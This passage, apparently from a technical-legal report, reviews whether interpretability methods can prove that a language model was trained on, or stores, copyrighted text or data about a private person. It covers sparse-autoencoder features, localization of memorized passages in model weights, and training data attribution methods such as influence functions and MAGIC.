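Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025), in *SCOPE*, used features to make models copy less. They ran two sets of text through Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B: news articles and book passages, which stood in for copyrighted material, and exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, which stood in for everything else. They scored each feature *i* by

Q(i) = P(feature i is more active on a random copyrighted text than on a random exam question).

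Each feature's score is its AUROC for telling the two sets apart. The 1,000 highest-scoring features, out of about 16,000, were set to zero whenever they became strongly active during generation.

They tested the method by giving each model the first 200 tokens of a passage and comparing its continuation with the real one. Each method's win rate is how often its output was less similar to the original than a rival method's output. Modifying Gemma raised its win rate on books from 6.8% to 70.9% and lowered its accuracy on the exam questions only from 67.3% to 66.7%. Doubling the activity of the features in Llama instead lowered its win rate from 8.7% to 4.1%.

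The selection of these features compared books and news with exam questions, not texts used in training with texts the model had never seen, so it would not support a plaintiff's claim that the model keeps copyrighted text in them. The labels of the top features are consistent with that comparison. One feature responds to dialogue between characters, another to transitions such as "We now turn to", and a third to social roles in historical settings. All three should respond just as readily to a novel written after the model was trained.

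Zhang and colleagues argue that the features capture more than topic or format, because the modified models still did well at answering questions about new articles and summarizing new books. But continuing a novel often requires writing dialogue, and neither of these tasks does. A model that cannot write dialogue will produce continuations less like the original, whether or not it had memorized the novel. To rule this out, one would make the same change to the models, have them continue novels published after their training, and check whether the continuations become less similar to the originals by the same amount.

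### Neurons that respond to Melville

In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) studied how individual neurons, rather than an autoencoder's features, respond to an author's prose. Enkhbayar compared the activations of the 355-million-weight model GPT-2 Medium on Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" and on an imitation of the same length by GPT-4. The activations of 27,122 of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers differed significantly between the two texts.

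About 1,640 neurons would pass his threshold by chance, so most of these neurons do respond to some difference between the texts. This is expected, because one text dates from 1853 and a machine wrote the other. The neurons he interpreted respond to short words like "said" and "took", to boundaries between clauses, and to certain participial phrases, all of which occur throughout English prose. The tests also overstate the significance of the differences, because the excerpts overlapped and came from only two texts. The paper gives the largest difference as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another.

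The most useful result is that disabling the neurons did not have the effect their activity suggested. Disabling 50 of the most discriminating neurons in one layer raised the literary style score of the generated text from 0.793 to 0.997. Disabling only the top neuron lowered the score by 13.4%, and disabling neurons across four layers lowered it by 20.7%. The test used only three prompts, so some of this variation may be noise. Enkhbayar concludes that a neuron's response to a kind of prose does not show that the neuron helps to produce it.

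The study did not test whether GPT-2 was trained on "Bartleby", so a lawyer could not rely on it to show that the method detects an author's work in a model. Thousands of neurons would probably also separate the imitation from an obscure Victorian story that no model had seen.

### A novel's characters and a private person

Suppose that an expert finds a feature that fires on the names of a novel's characters and on little else. How much does that raise the probability that the developer used the novel? The answer depends on the likelihood ratio:

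LR = P(such a feature | trained on the novel) / P(such a feature | trained only on other text about it).

Other text related to the novel includes reviews, fan pages, study guides and quotations. After an investigator finds a feature that responds to the novel, the odds that the developer used the novel are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio (LR).

For a famous novel, the ratio will be close to 1, because the web contains so much about its hero that a model would almost certainly learn to recognize him without the book. Even for the less famous *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B could name the narrator despite having memorized almost none of the text. A feature for a minor character whom few reviewers mention would be better evidence, although the model is less likely to have one.

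The ratio may be much higher for a private person, such as a man whose name appears in one local court report and on a few other pages, because the model had few other ways to learn about him. The table uses invented but plausible probabilities and assumes a 10% chance, before anyone looked for a feature, that the developer used the item.

| What the feature responds to | Chance of finding it if the item was used | Chance if it was not | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of use |
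|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero of a famous novel | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 10% |
| Minor character in the same novel | 20% | 10% | 2 | 18% |
| Private person, few false alarms | 15% | 1% | 15 | 63% |
| Private person, more false alarms | 15% | 6% | 2.5 | 22% |

The last row uses the lowest false alarm rate that Ferrando and colleagues found for new songs. If their rates held for people, then even a "known" feature that fired on every person in the training data could not give a ratio above 1/0.06, or about 17, for the smaller Gemma model, 7.5 for Llama and 4.5 for the larger Gemma model. Those ratios would raise a starting probability of 10% to 65%, 45% and 34%, so only the result for the smaller Gemma model would meet a standard of "more likely than not". A common name would make false alarms more frequent, since the feature may be responding to someone else with that name.

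The private person may also need to prove less. To show that OpenAI used a particular court report, he has to exclude the other pages that mention him. If he only wants to show that the model holds something about him, it does not matter which page it came from. But the "known" feature is the same for everyone the model recognizes and gives no hint of what it has learned about any of them. Someone in Holmen's position could not use it to find out whether the false murder story is still in the weights. (Whether a feature tied to one person is itself personal data is a separate legal question.)

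Searching thousands of features multiplies false alarms, just as testing every passage of a book does. The likelihood ratio therefore has to account for the whole search, including the features the expert looked at and discarded.

### Facts, style and wording

Even a feature that could only have come from the novel would not show that the model contains anything copyright protects. Features mostly respond to subjects, facts, grammar and style, whereas copyright covers a work's wording and in some cases its characters. For example, a "Bartleby" neuron that responds to "said" and "took" is responding to common verbs, which copyright does not protect.

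A feature could in principle respond to the wording of a passage. An expert could test this by writing several careful paraphrases that keep the events, names and tone but change the sentences. If the feature activates on the original but not on the paraphrases, it responds to the wording and not only to the story.

That would still be evidence of recognition rather than storage, because the expert supplies the passage and only observes how the model processes it. A single feature has one value per token, which is not enough to reconstruct a paragraph. To connect the feature to a stored copy, the expert would have to show that disabling it stops the model from reciting this passage but not from reciting others. This test requires a model that can recite the passage, and that recitation would already prove most of the case.

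### Whether another expert would find the same feature

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and different starting points (seeds) lead to different features. According to Lim and colleagues, an earlier study by Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. A defendant's expert could therefore repeat the plaintiff's procedure correctly with a different seed and not find the feature.

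Newer results vary widely with the settings. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. With ten times as much training, the share of these rarely reappearing features was still about 8%. Lim and colleagues compared three runs on a small Pythia model. When 64 features could be active at once, 64% of features had matches in both other runs, but only 3.4% did when 256 could be active. Most features in the 256-feature setting hardly ever fired, but even among those that fired more often, only about 16% were stable.

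Rare features are the least reproducible, which makes it harder to find a reliable feature for a private person. When Song and colleagues matched the features of separate runs as closely as they could, the average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for those active at most 2.4 times in a million tokens. Most names are rare. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) finds that even among countries, a few account for most mentions in the training data of OLMo 2, and *LMEnt* (2025) places 99.7% of the entities in Wikipedia outside its most frequent group. An autoencoder is therefore least likely to reliably capture the features that would point most clearly to one source.

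A feature can also miss text that it should respond to. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new passages similar to those that activate a feature. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored well on the usual automated test, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples, so the failures were not due to poor imitation.

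Those shares are fairly small, about 6% and 2%, but the test left out the features that matter most in a dispute over one book. The researchers kept only 2,061 of their initial 10,000 features, dropping those that fired on too few passages or needed a long context. They also found that larger autoencoders, which are more likely to have a feature for something specific, have lower sensitivity on average. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specialized feature can fire in place of a general one, as when a mathematics feature does not fire on algebra because an algebra feature does. A character's feature might likewise not fire in a chapter where a more specific feature is active.

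A feature's label can also be inaccurate. Tian and colleagues found that giving the language model a feature's automated label made the passages it wrote less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. A label might also be too specific. For example, a feature labelled "characters in *The Hunger Games*" might respond to any teenagers in danger. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) classes a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples. For stronger support, the label must predict the feature's activity on unseen text, including passages chosen because they almost fit the label.

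A convincing label on a feature does not prove that the model learned what the label describes. The most damaging result for a training data proof comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on the activations of GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the resulting features still got high scores for their labels, although the model had never been trained. An autoencoder can evidently find regularities in the input text itself, which pass through the random weights.

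### Replies from the defenders of features

Song and colleagues argue that the instability of autoencoder features is largely a matter of design, and reach an average similarity of 0.80 between runs with TopK autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues found an older design with a sparsity penalty much more stable than TopK. Almost all of its features recurred, though it reconstructed the activations less accurately. The two studies measure stability differently, so neither design is a safe choice for an expert who has to defend it.

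A second reply is that the unstable features may be different descriptions of the same structure in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one shared plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 individual features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the learned directions still showed the shared structure. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features from different runs covered largely the same space.

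This defends the method as science more than it helps a litigant. In GPT-2, the unstable features together spanned roughly 60% of the available dimensions, by a standard measure of effective dimension. Two experts could agree on a space that large without agreeing on anything about a particular novel. The finding that stable features account for most of what the model does is more useful to a litigant, because an expert could restrict the evidence to features that recur across runs. Lim and colleagues can predict from a single run which features will recur, with an AUROC of 0.87. But they considered only features that fired at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, which would exclude features for nearly every private person.

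The third reply is to use causal tests. If changing a feature changes the model's behavior, as in the work on known entities, the feature is more than a pattern in the expert's data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate the steps in this inference. A model may contain information that it never uses, and an intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does. An intervention can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by activating a normally dormant pathway, which did not reveal how the model usually reaches its answer.

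Even a flawless causal test shows only what a feature does, not which training data produced it. A feature that makes the model name a novel's hero will have the same effect whether the model learned the name from the book or from reviews.

### Controls that would make a feature informative

The easiest control is a work published after the model's training data ended, as similar as possible to the disputed one and ideally by the same author. Robert Langdon is the hero of both *The Da Vinci Code* and Dan Brown's 2025 novel, which Cooper and colleagues used to calibrate their extraction test. A feature for Langdon should fire on both books, although Llama 3.1 cannot have been trained on the newer one. That would show that the feature responds to the character and cannot identify the book. For a private person, the controls would be comparable people who first appeared in public after the cutoff,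 along with invented names of similar form.

An expert should also choose the search rule before looking at the disputed work, and repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model, with several autoencoder seeds. If the same procedure finds "a feature for the novel" in random weights, then finding one in the trained model is not evidence that it was trained on the novel.

None of these controls measures the likelihood ratio, which depends on what the model would contain if it had been trained on the reviews but not on the book. To measure it, researchers would have to train pairs of models that differ only in whether the work was included, with the reviews and fan pages in both. Testing one pair would give a single yes or no for each model. A better design would use 200 novels in the coin-toss experiment proposed for probes, and count how often the fixed search finds a feature for the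 included novels and for the excluded ones. Training a new autoencoder on each of several models would show how much the counts depend on chance.

With 100 novels in each group, such an experiment could easily distinguish rates of 20% and 5%. It could not reliably distinguish 95% from 90%, but a difference that small would be of no use in court. Researchers would also want to know how often the training data mentioned each book or person outside the work itself. For models with public training data, *LMEnt* offers a way to find more of these mentions than searching for the name would. Researchers could then report the ratio separately for heavily discussed and barely discussed works, so that an expert would not have to apply a figure measured on obscure novels to a bestseller.

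## Locating memorized text inside the weights

A feature shows at most that a model recognizes a work. If an expert could show that particular weights hold a particular passage, a plaintiff would have something closer to an ordinary exhibit. The developer could then hardly argue that the weights contain only general statistics about language, and a court or data protection authority could order it to erase those weights and keep the rest. Researchers have found components that strongly affect whether a model recites memorized text, but it is much less clear that these components store the text.

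### Three ways of searching, applied to one sentence

According to the Stanford AI Lab, most language models with about 7 billion weights have memorized the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter novel, in which Mr. and Mrs. Dursley are proud to be "perfectly normal, thank you very much". Given the sentence up to "normal", these models continue with "thank you very much".

Ablation is the simplest way to find the components responsible. An expert sets the output of one component to zero and runs the prompt again. The component might be a single neuron or an attention head, which is a part of a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. If "thank you very much" disappears, this recitation depended on the component. The expert must also check that the model still handles unrelated text, because damaging the whole model would stop the recitation too. A second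 check is that disabling random components of the same size does not make the phrase disappear.

Activation patching disturbs the model less. The expert runs the model on a random text and saves its activations, then runs it on the Dursley prompt but replaces the activations at one token and one layer with the saved ones. If the model still produces "thank", that spot did not matter. After repeating this with many random texts at every token and layer, the expert can score how strongly a generated word depends on the prompt:

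dependence = the highest value, over all spots, of P(the word changes | the activations at that spot are replaced).

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) used this method in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. In the Dursley example, "thank" depended on the activations for the family's name in a middle layer, while "much" depended only on "very" and "thank", which the model had just generated. No single location in the prompt's activations held the whole phrase.

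Patching shows where the phrase emerges during processing, but only the weights persist between prompts. Gradient-based localization searches the weights directly. The expert computes the model's loss *L* on "thank you very much" and then calculates how much a tiny change in each weight would alter it. If raising a weight by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.02, the gradient for that weight is 20. A component's score can then be its largest gradient, ignoring the sign:

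score(c) = max |∂L/∂w| over all weights w in component c.

This method covers every weight in one calculation, so it is much faster than disabling components one at a time. However, it only predicts the effect of tiny changes, and the expert still has to alter the weights to confirm the result.

### An attention head that responds to rare words

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) applied the gradient method to GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data, and it reproduced the next 50 exactly for 442 of them. These memorized paragraphs had larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs did. One attention head in a low layer stood out, and it attended mainly to the rarest tokens in the prompt. In one paragraph, replacing one such token, the word "email",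 with a random token shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation began.

To test whether they had found the right weights, the researchers adjusted only the 0.1% with the largest gradients. They minimized

−L(memorized paragraph) + D(other paragraphs),

where D measures how far the model's predictions on other paragraphs have moved from the original ones. The first term makes the model worse at the memorized paragraph and the second penalizes side effects. This removed more memorized text, with less damage to other text, than adjusting all the weights did. Adjusting a random 0.1% did not work.

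The selected weights clearly matter for recitation. But Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the attention head may combine a paragraph's rare words into a signature that the model uses to look the paragraph up. If so, the head mainly helps the model find the text rather than storing it. They also describe memorization as spread over several layers, and their activation patching experiments identified different components.

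### A model that never saw the passage

Huang and colleagues had a control that most localization studies lack. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on data that differed only in one set of passages. The treatment model's data included these passages, which were published after the Pythia data was collected, repeated at a fixed rate. The control model's data did not. This allowed a small-scale comparison that an outsider cannot make for a commercial model.

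Huang and colleagues also show that a model can complete a text exactly without having memorized it. Pythia 6.9B correctly completes a list of liver enzyme abbreviations that occurs only once in its training data, but so does a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on that text. They found similar explanations for the other rare sequences that the model seemed to have memorized. Of these, 54% followed a template, 21% were variants of other text, 17% continued a pattern such as a number series, and 8% combined common phrases. When they inserted a new passage into training once, the 6.9-billion-weight model could reproduce an average of about 12 tokens of it at best.

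A defendant could use this result to challenge evidence based on a short or formulaic match, and a developer that has kept its old checkpoints could run the same test on a disputed passage. The result helps much less against long extracts from a novel, because the study's threshold for these sequences was only 32 tokens.

The two versions also allowed Huang and colleagues to measure how much recitation relies on general language ability. In the 160-million-weight model, the control correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens in the memorized passages. For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied activations from the treatment model into the control and compared three success rates for each component:

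R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none).

Here p_out is how often the control produces the memorized token when it receives the component's output from the treatment model. The rate p_in is how often it does so when it receives only the component's input from that model and computes the output with its own weights. The rate p_none is how often it does so when it receives neither. If the rates are 70%, 45% and 10%, then R is (45 − 10)/(70 − 10), or 58%. A high R means that the control's component, which never trained on the passage, can produce most of the same increase from the same input.

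R was above 50% in most layers but around 30% in a few low layers, so those are the best candidates for holding something specific to the passages. But copying a single layer's activations could make the control produce one or two memorized tokens, and almost never four. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization is intertwined with general language ability. Consistent with this, later checkpoints memorized longer stretches of the same passages than earlier ones, and usually memorized normal text better than the same tokens in scrambled order.

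The 25% figure would not support a developer who argued from these findings that its model composes text and does not store it. The figure measures predictions of single tokens, each made with the correct preceding text supplied. If the control had an independent 25% chance of predicting each token, it would get ten in a row right about once in a million attempts. General ability reduces how much a model has to store about a passage, much as a compression program leaves out what it can predict, but the treatment model still had to learn the rest from the passage.

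### Images traced to a handful of neurons

The most striking claims to have located memorized content concern image generators. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by an embedding, a list of numbers computed from the user's prompt. The result normally varies with the starting noise, but for a memorized image the model returns nearly the same picture every time.

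Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, used this difference to search for the neurons responsible. They concentrated on layers that feed the prompt into the image and looked for neurons whose activity on a memorized prompt was far outside its normal range:

z = (activity on this prompt − average activity) / standard deviation.

The researchers switched off neurons with a z-score above 5 or below −5, and lowered the threshold until the first denoising step varied with the starting noise as it does for ordinary prompts. They then switched the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and left off only those that had to stay off to prevent copying.

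For images that the model reproduced exactly, the median number of neurons involved was four, and for 28 prompts a single neuron was enough. Switching these neurons off lowered the similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 is identical, while switching off random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. But two neurons were involved in 17% of the prompts that produced exact copies. One was associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, so neither can store only one particular image. Hintersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out.

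*Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) proposes another way to find and remove the responsible weights, based on a pruning method called Wanda. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *Finding DoRI*. They adjusted the embedding directly instead of trying new prompts, taking 50 small steps to bring the output closer to the supposedly deleted image. The table gives the share of images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

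| Images and model | With the original prompt | With an adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized images, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorized images, after Wanda pruning | 0% | 72% |
| Images not memorized, unaltered model | 0% | 0% |

The last row is an essential control because an embedding adjusted for long enough can make the model generate almost any image. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that reliably producing an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps.

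The researchers also adjusted 100 random embeddings to make the model generate a single memorized image, and all 100 did. The model's activations varied about as much across these embeddings as across prompts for different memorized images. The weights selected by the localization methods also overlapped no more across these embeddings than across different images. An expert who used a different embedding could therefore identify different weights as the location of the same image.

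Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization in these models is not local. Their results show that two methods failed to find a compact store, but do not rule one out. Adjusting the whole model, with many triggers for each image, did work. Adjusted embeddings then recovered only 2% of the images, and picture quality did not suffer.

### Separating recitation from other abilities

Newer work on language models looks for weights that support recitation in general. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For each memorized text, the loss is very sensitive in a few directions, but these differ from text to text. When the researchers average over a large sample, the directions that only a few texts use therefore look flat,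 while those that nearly all texts use stay curved.

They therefore kept the curved directions and removed the flat ones. For a matrix of weights, they estimated curvature from two sets of directions, one for the activations going in and one for the gradients coming back. Each pair of directions has the approximate curvature

curvature(i, j) = λ_i × μ_j,

where λ_i is the strength of gradient direction i and μ_j the strength of activation direction j. They kept the highest-ranking pairs until these made up 60% of the total, and did this in three of the 32 layers of OLMo 2 7B.

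Editing the model reduced exact recitation of memorized training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the method, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method trained on known memorized passages reduced recitation of the quotations to 60%. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on factual questions without a source text and 66–74% on mathematics. In one problem, it correctly set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160 but answered 220 instead of 260.

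This is good evidence that recitation and some kinds of reasoning rely on different directions in the weights. It does not show whether the model memorized a particular novel, because the edit treats all rarely used directions alike. The same limit applies to image models. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that a related measure can indicate when a model starts to memorize but does not reflect how many copies of an individual image were in the training data.

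Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, came closer to locating individual passages. They estimated how much each weight in the Pythia models had contributed to learning 64 memorized sequences. In the 1-billion-weight model, setting about 20,000 weights (0.002%) to zero stopped all exact recitation in the sample and barely changed the loss on other text. In models of up to 1 billion weights, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop exact recitation.

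Eichin and colleagues take the experiment as confirmation that they had found where the memories are. It seems more likely that they found a route many passages share, since intervening on one head stopped the recitation of a whole collection of unrelated passages. Their own measurements show the influence of training spread across the model. That influence was most closely aligned with the memorized passages in the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately, but most of the weights they set to zero were in the attention parts. Other work also suggests that passages share these routes. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that texts of the same kind depend on the same heads, and that the pattern differs between model families. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports suppressing recitation by removing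 attention heads classed as redundant.

Ordinary training may even discourage models from storing memorized text separately from their general abilities. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times, and others on stories with random strings attached. Removing the natural stories from the trained models damaged their general ability more than removing the random strings, which did relatively little harm. This suggests that experiments with random strings make deletion look easier than it would be for a novel.

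Ghosal and colleagues then built the separation into training. Each document activated its own fixed selection of neurons from a reserved pool, and the researchers switched off the whole pool after training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, switching it off closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and unseen ones, and general performance fell little or not at all. A developer could therefore design a model in which memorized text is easier to find and remove. But the documents shared the reserved neurons, and some of the memorization remained outside the pool.

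### From a location to a copy

Ablation shows that a component is necessary for one recitation under one set of conditions. It does not show that the component stores the passage, just as cutting a printer's cable stops a document from printing even though the document was never in the cable. An expert could test for storage by transplanting the suspected weights into a matched control model that never trained on the passage. If the control then recited the passage, and transplants of other weights had no such effect, that would be strong evidence that the suspected weights store it. Huang and colleagues transplanted activations rather than weights, but their transplants failed to produce even four tokens, which suggests that few passages would pass this test.

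The second weakness is that a deleted passage may come back. Huang and colleagues tested three removal methods on GPT-Neo 125M, including the selective adjustment by Stoehr and colleagues. After removal, the model no longer continued Shakespeare's first sonnet from its opening lines, but it continued correctly when the prompt included a few more lines. For two of the methods, the share of passages the model could recite for a full 50 tokens rose from 22% with the original prompts to 56% when the researchers tried about 1,000 variations of each prompt. The third method, which removed neurons, suppressed the passages more reliably but often left the model repeating itself. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that their edit removes memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

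This weakness can help a plaintiff. If a passage returns after the developer has "deleted" it, it was still in the weights, provided that the new prompts do not supply the missing words and a control model does not produce them. For a person who wants false information erased, a developer's demonstration with the original question proves little. The developer should have to test whether the information returns when the question is reworded in many ways and after a short period of further training on unrelated text.

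Failure to locate memorized text in the weights does not help the defendant much either. Stoehr and colleagues emphasize low layers, Dai and colleagues traced a membership effect to middle ones, and Merullo and colleagues edited layers in the upper part of the model. Despite this disagreement about location, the models still recited the text. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization depends on whether someone can reconstruct the work, not on whether it is stored in one place. Similarly, a compressed file can contain a book without having a separate stretch of bits for each sentence. It is for the courts to decide whether the law of copying leads to the same conclusion.

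Extracting a passage already shows that the model stores it, so successfully localizing the passage in the weights would help a plaintiff mainly with remedies. A developer that can remove one novel without harming the model has a weaker argument against an order to do so. The plaintiff could also use a localization specific to the passage to answer the objection that the prompt or an online search supplied the words, because changing the weights would stop the recitation while the prompt stayed the same. However, running the model offline with a short prompt would answer that objection with less work.

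Localization also cannot replace extraction. Stoehr, Hintersdorf, Eichin and their respective colleagues each began with material that the model already reproduced, because they needed a recitation to interrupt. The method of Merullo and colleagues needs a list of memorized passages only to choose layers, but it does not single out any one text. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, so the book's author would have no recitation to trace.

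## Tracing outputs back to training data

Training data attribution estimates how much each training item contributed to a given model output. Unlike localization, it does not require the model to recite a work. In principle, it could show that *Sandman Slim* shaped a model's answer about the novel's narrator. But the accurate methods require access to the training data, and anyone with that access can check directly whether the book is there. Attribution is therefore better suited to measuring how much a work influenced an output than to proving that a developer used it.

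### Leaving one item out

A training item's contribution to an output is the difference that leaving the item out of training would have made. Researchers usually measure it as a difference in loss. For example, if a model's total loss on a sentence is 20.0 but would have been 20.5 without a certain article in the training data, the article contributed 0.5. Without the article, the model would have been about 39% less likely to produce the sentence.

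Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so two models trained on the same data differ. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore distinguishes the effect of training data on one specific model, with those choices held fixed, from its average effect over many training runs. A claim for damages over a released model seems to require the effect on that model, while a license fee agreed before training would have to be based on the average.

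Nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for every training item. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the effect from the finished model. For a training item *z* and an output *q*,

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on the training item, has one number per weight, showing how strongly training on the item pulls that weight. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives an estimate of how far the weights would move without the item. They move less in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving in those directions would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data. Multiplying by ∇L(q), the gradient of the loss on the output,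 adds up the effects of these movements on that loss. Dividing the result by the number of training items gives the predicted change.

In a hypothetical model with two weights and 1,000 training items, one item's gradient is (2, 1) and the output's gradient is (1, 3). The curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. Dividing the item's gradient by the curvature for each weight gives (0.5, 2), so the influence is 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 6.5. Leaving the item out should raise the loss on the output by 6.5 / 1,000 = 0.0065.

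The formula holds only if training has reached a true minimum of the loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train neural networks that far, and that the loss may curve downward in some directions. Researchers usually add a small constant to the curvature matrix H so that they can invert it, but this shifts the estimate away from the effect of leaving an item out of training.

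### Approximations for large models

For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries. K-FAC approximates H separately for each layer by combining two small matrices, one for activations and one for gradients, as the curvature method of Merullo and colleagues does. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 280 trillion to 34 million. A refinement, EK-FAC, measures the curvature along each resulting direction instead of inferring it from the two matrices.

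Grosse and colleagues first applied EK-FAC to large language models in 2023, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They judged the results mainly by reading the highest-ranked training texts. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the study found that the scores depended more on shared surface features than on shared meaning, although the matches became more abstract in larger models. Ruis and colleagues later found that documents supporting a model's factual answers were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

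Gradient similarity needs less computation because it ignores curvature. The score is ∇L(q)ᵀ∇L(z), which is 5 in the example above. Other methods lie between these extremes. TRAK, for instance, compresses each gradient into a short list of numbers with a random projection and roughly corrects for curvature.

Storage is a further obstacle. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) note in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that one training item's gradient takes up 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. A million items would therefore need 16 petabytes. The paper's method keeps less than 16 kilobytes per item. On OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, it reproduced the EK-FAC rankings about as well as rival methods that used over 100 times the space. This shows that the compression loses little, but the comparison did not test whether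 the EK-FAC rankings were correct.

### Searching for matching text

A simpler kind of tool searches the training data for the output's exact wording. *OLMoTrace* (2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. It compares a response with trillions of training tokens in about 4.5 seconds and highlights the passages that appear word for word in the data. It finds the longest matching run of words starting at each position in the response, prioritizes runs made of rare words, and retrieves the training documents that contain those runs.

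OLMoTrace's highlighting needs checking before anyone relies on it as evidence. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes that the tool merges overlapping matches. If one page contains "the old man rowed out to" and another contains "rowed out to the reef at dawn", it can highlight a whole sentence that appears in neither. It can also miss a source after small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on computer code by renaming the variables, which broke longer passages into short fragments that many files share. OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first.

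Even an exact match between an output and a training document does not show how much the document influenced the output. A model may produce a stock phrase that appears on a million pages, and leaving out any one of those pages would not change the output. A textbook may also have taught the model to solve a problem even if the model's answer shares no sentences with the book. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) therefore treats causal influence, not shared wording, as the aim of attribution, although shared wording may matter more to a copyright plaintiff.

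### Checking the estimates by retraining

The standard test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove a random share of the training data, often 1%, retrain the model and record its loss on an output. The method predicts this loss by adding up the scores of the individual items. After repeating this for many random subsets, they compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

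Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the exact influence of training data on a specific model's output by working backward through every step of the model's training. This takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it must be repeated for every output. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce the computation by handling several outputs in each backward pass. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on models they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic.

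| Study | Training under study | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Fine-tuning of a model with 2 billion weights | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | The same | EK-FAC and TRAK | About 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Fine-tuning of a model with 92 million weights | MAGIC | 0.995 |
| Chen and colleagues | The same | One backward pass per five outputs | 0.55 |
| Chen and colleagues | The same | One backward pass per ten outputs | 0.39 |
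| Lee and colleagues | 100 steps in the training of a model with 152 million weights | MAGIC | 0.86–0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | All 30,518 steps in the training of a model with 86 million weights | MAGIC, stabilized | 0.17–0.22 |

Attribution is therefore highly accurate for short stretches of training on small models. A novelist's dispute usually concerns the long first phase of training on trillions of tokens, and the last row is the closest comparison. In that experiment, the gradient that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over the whole run, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and nearly 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth kept the scores within range, but they were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

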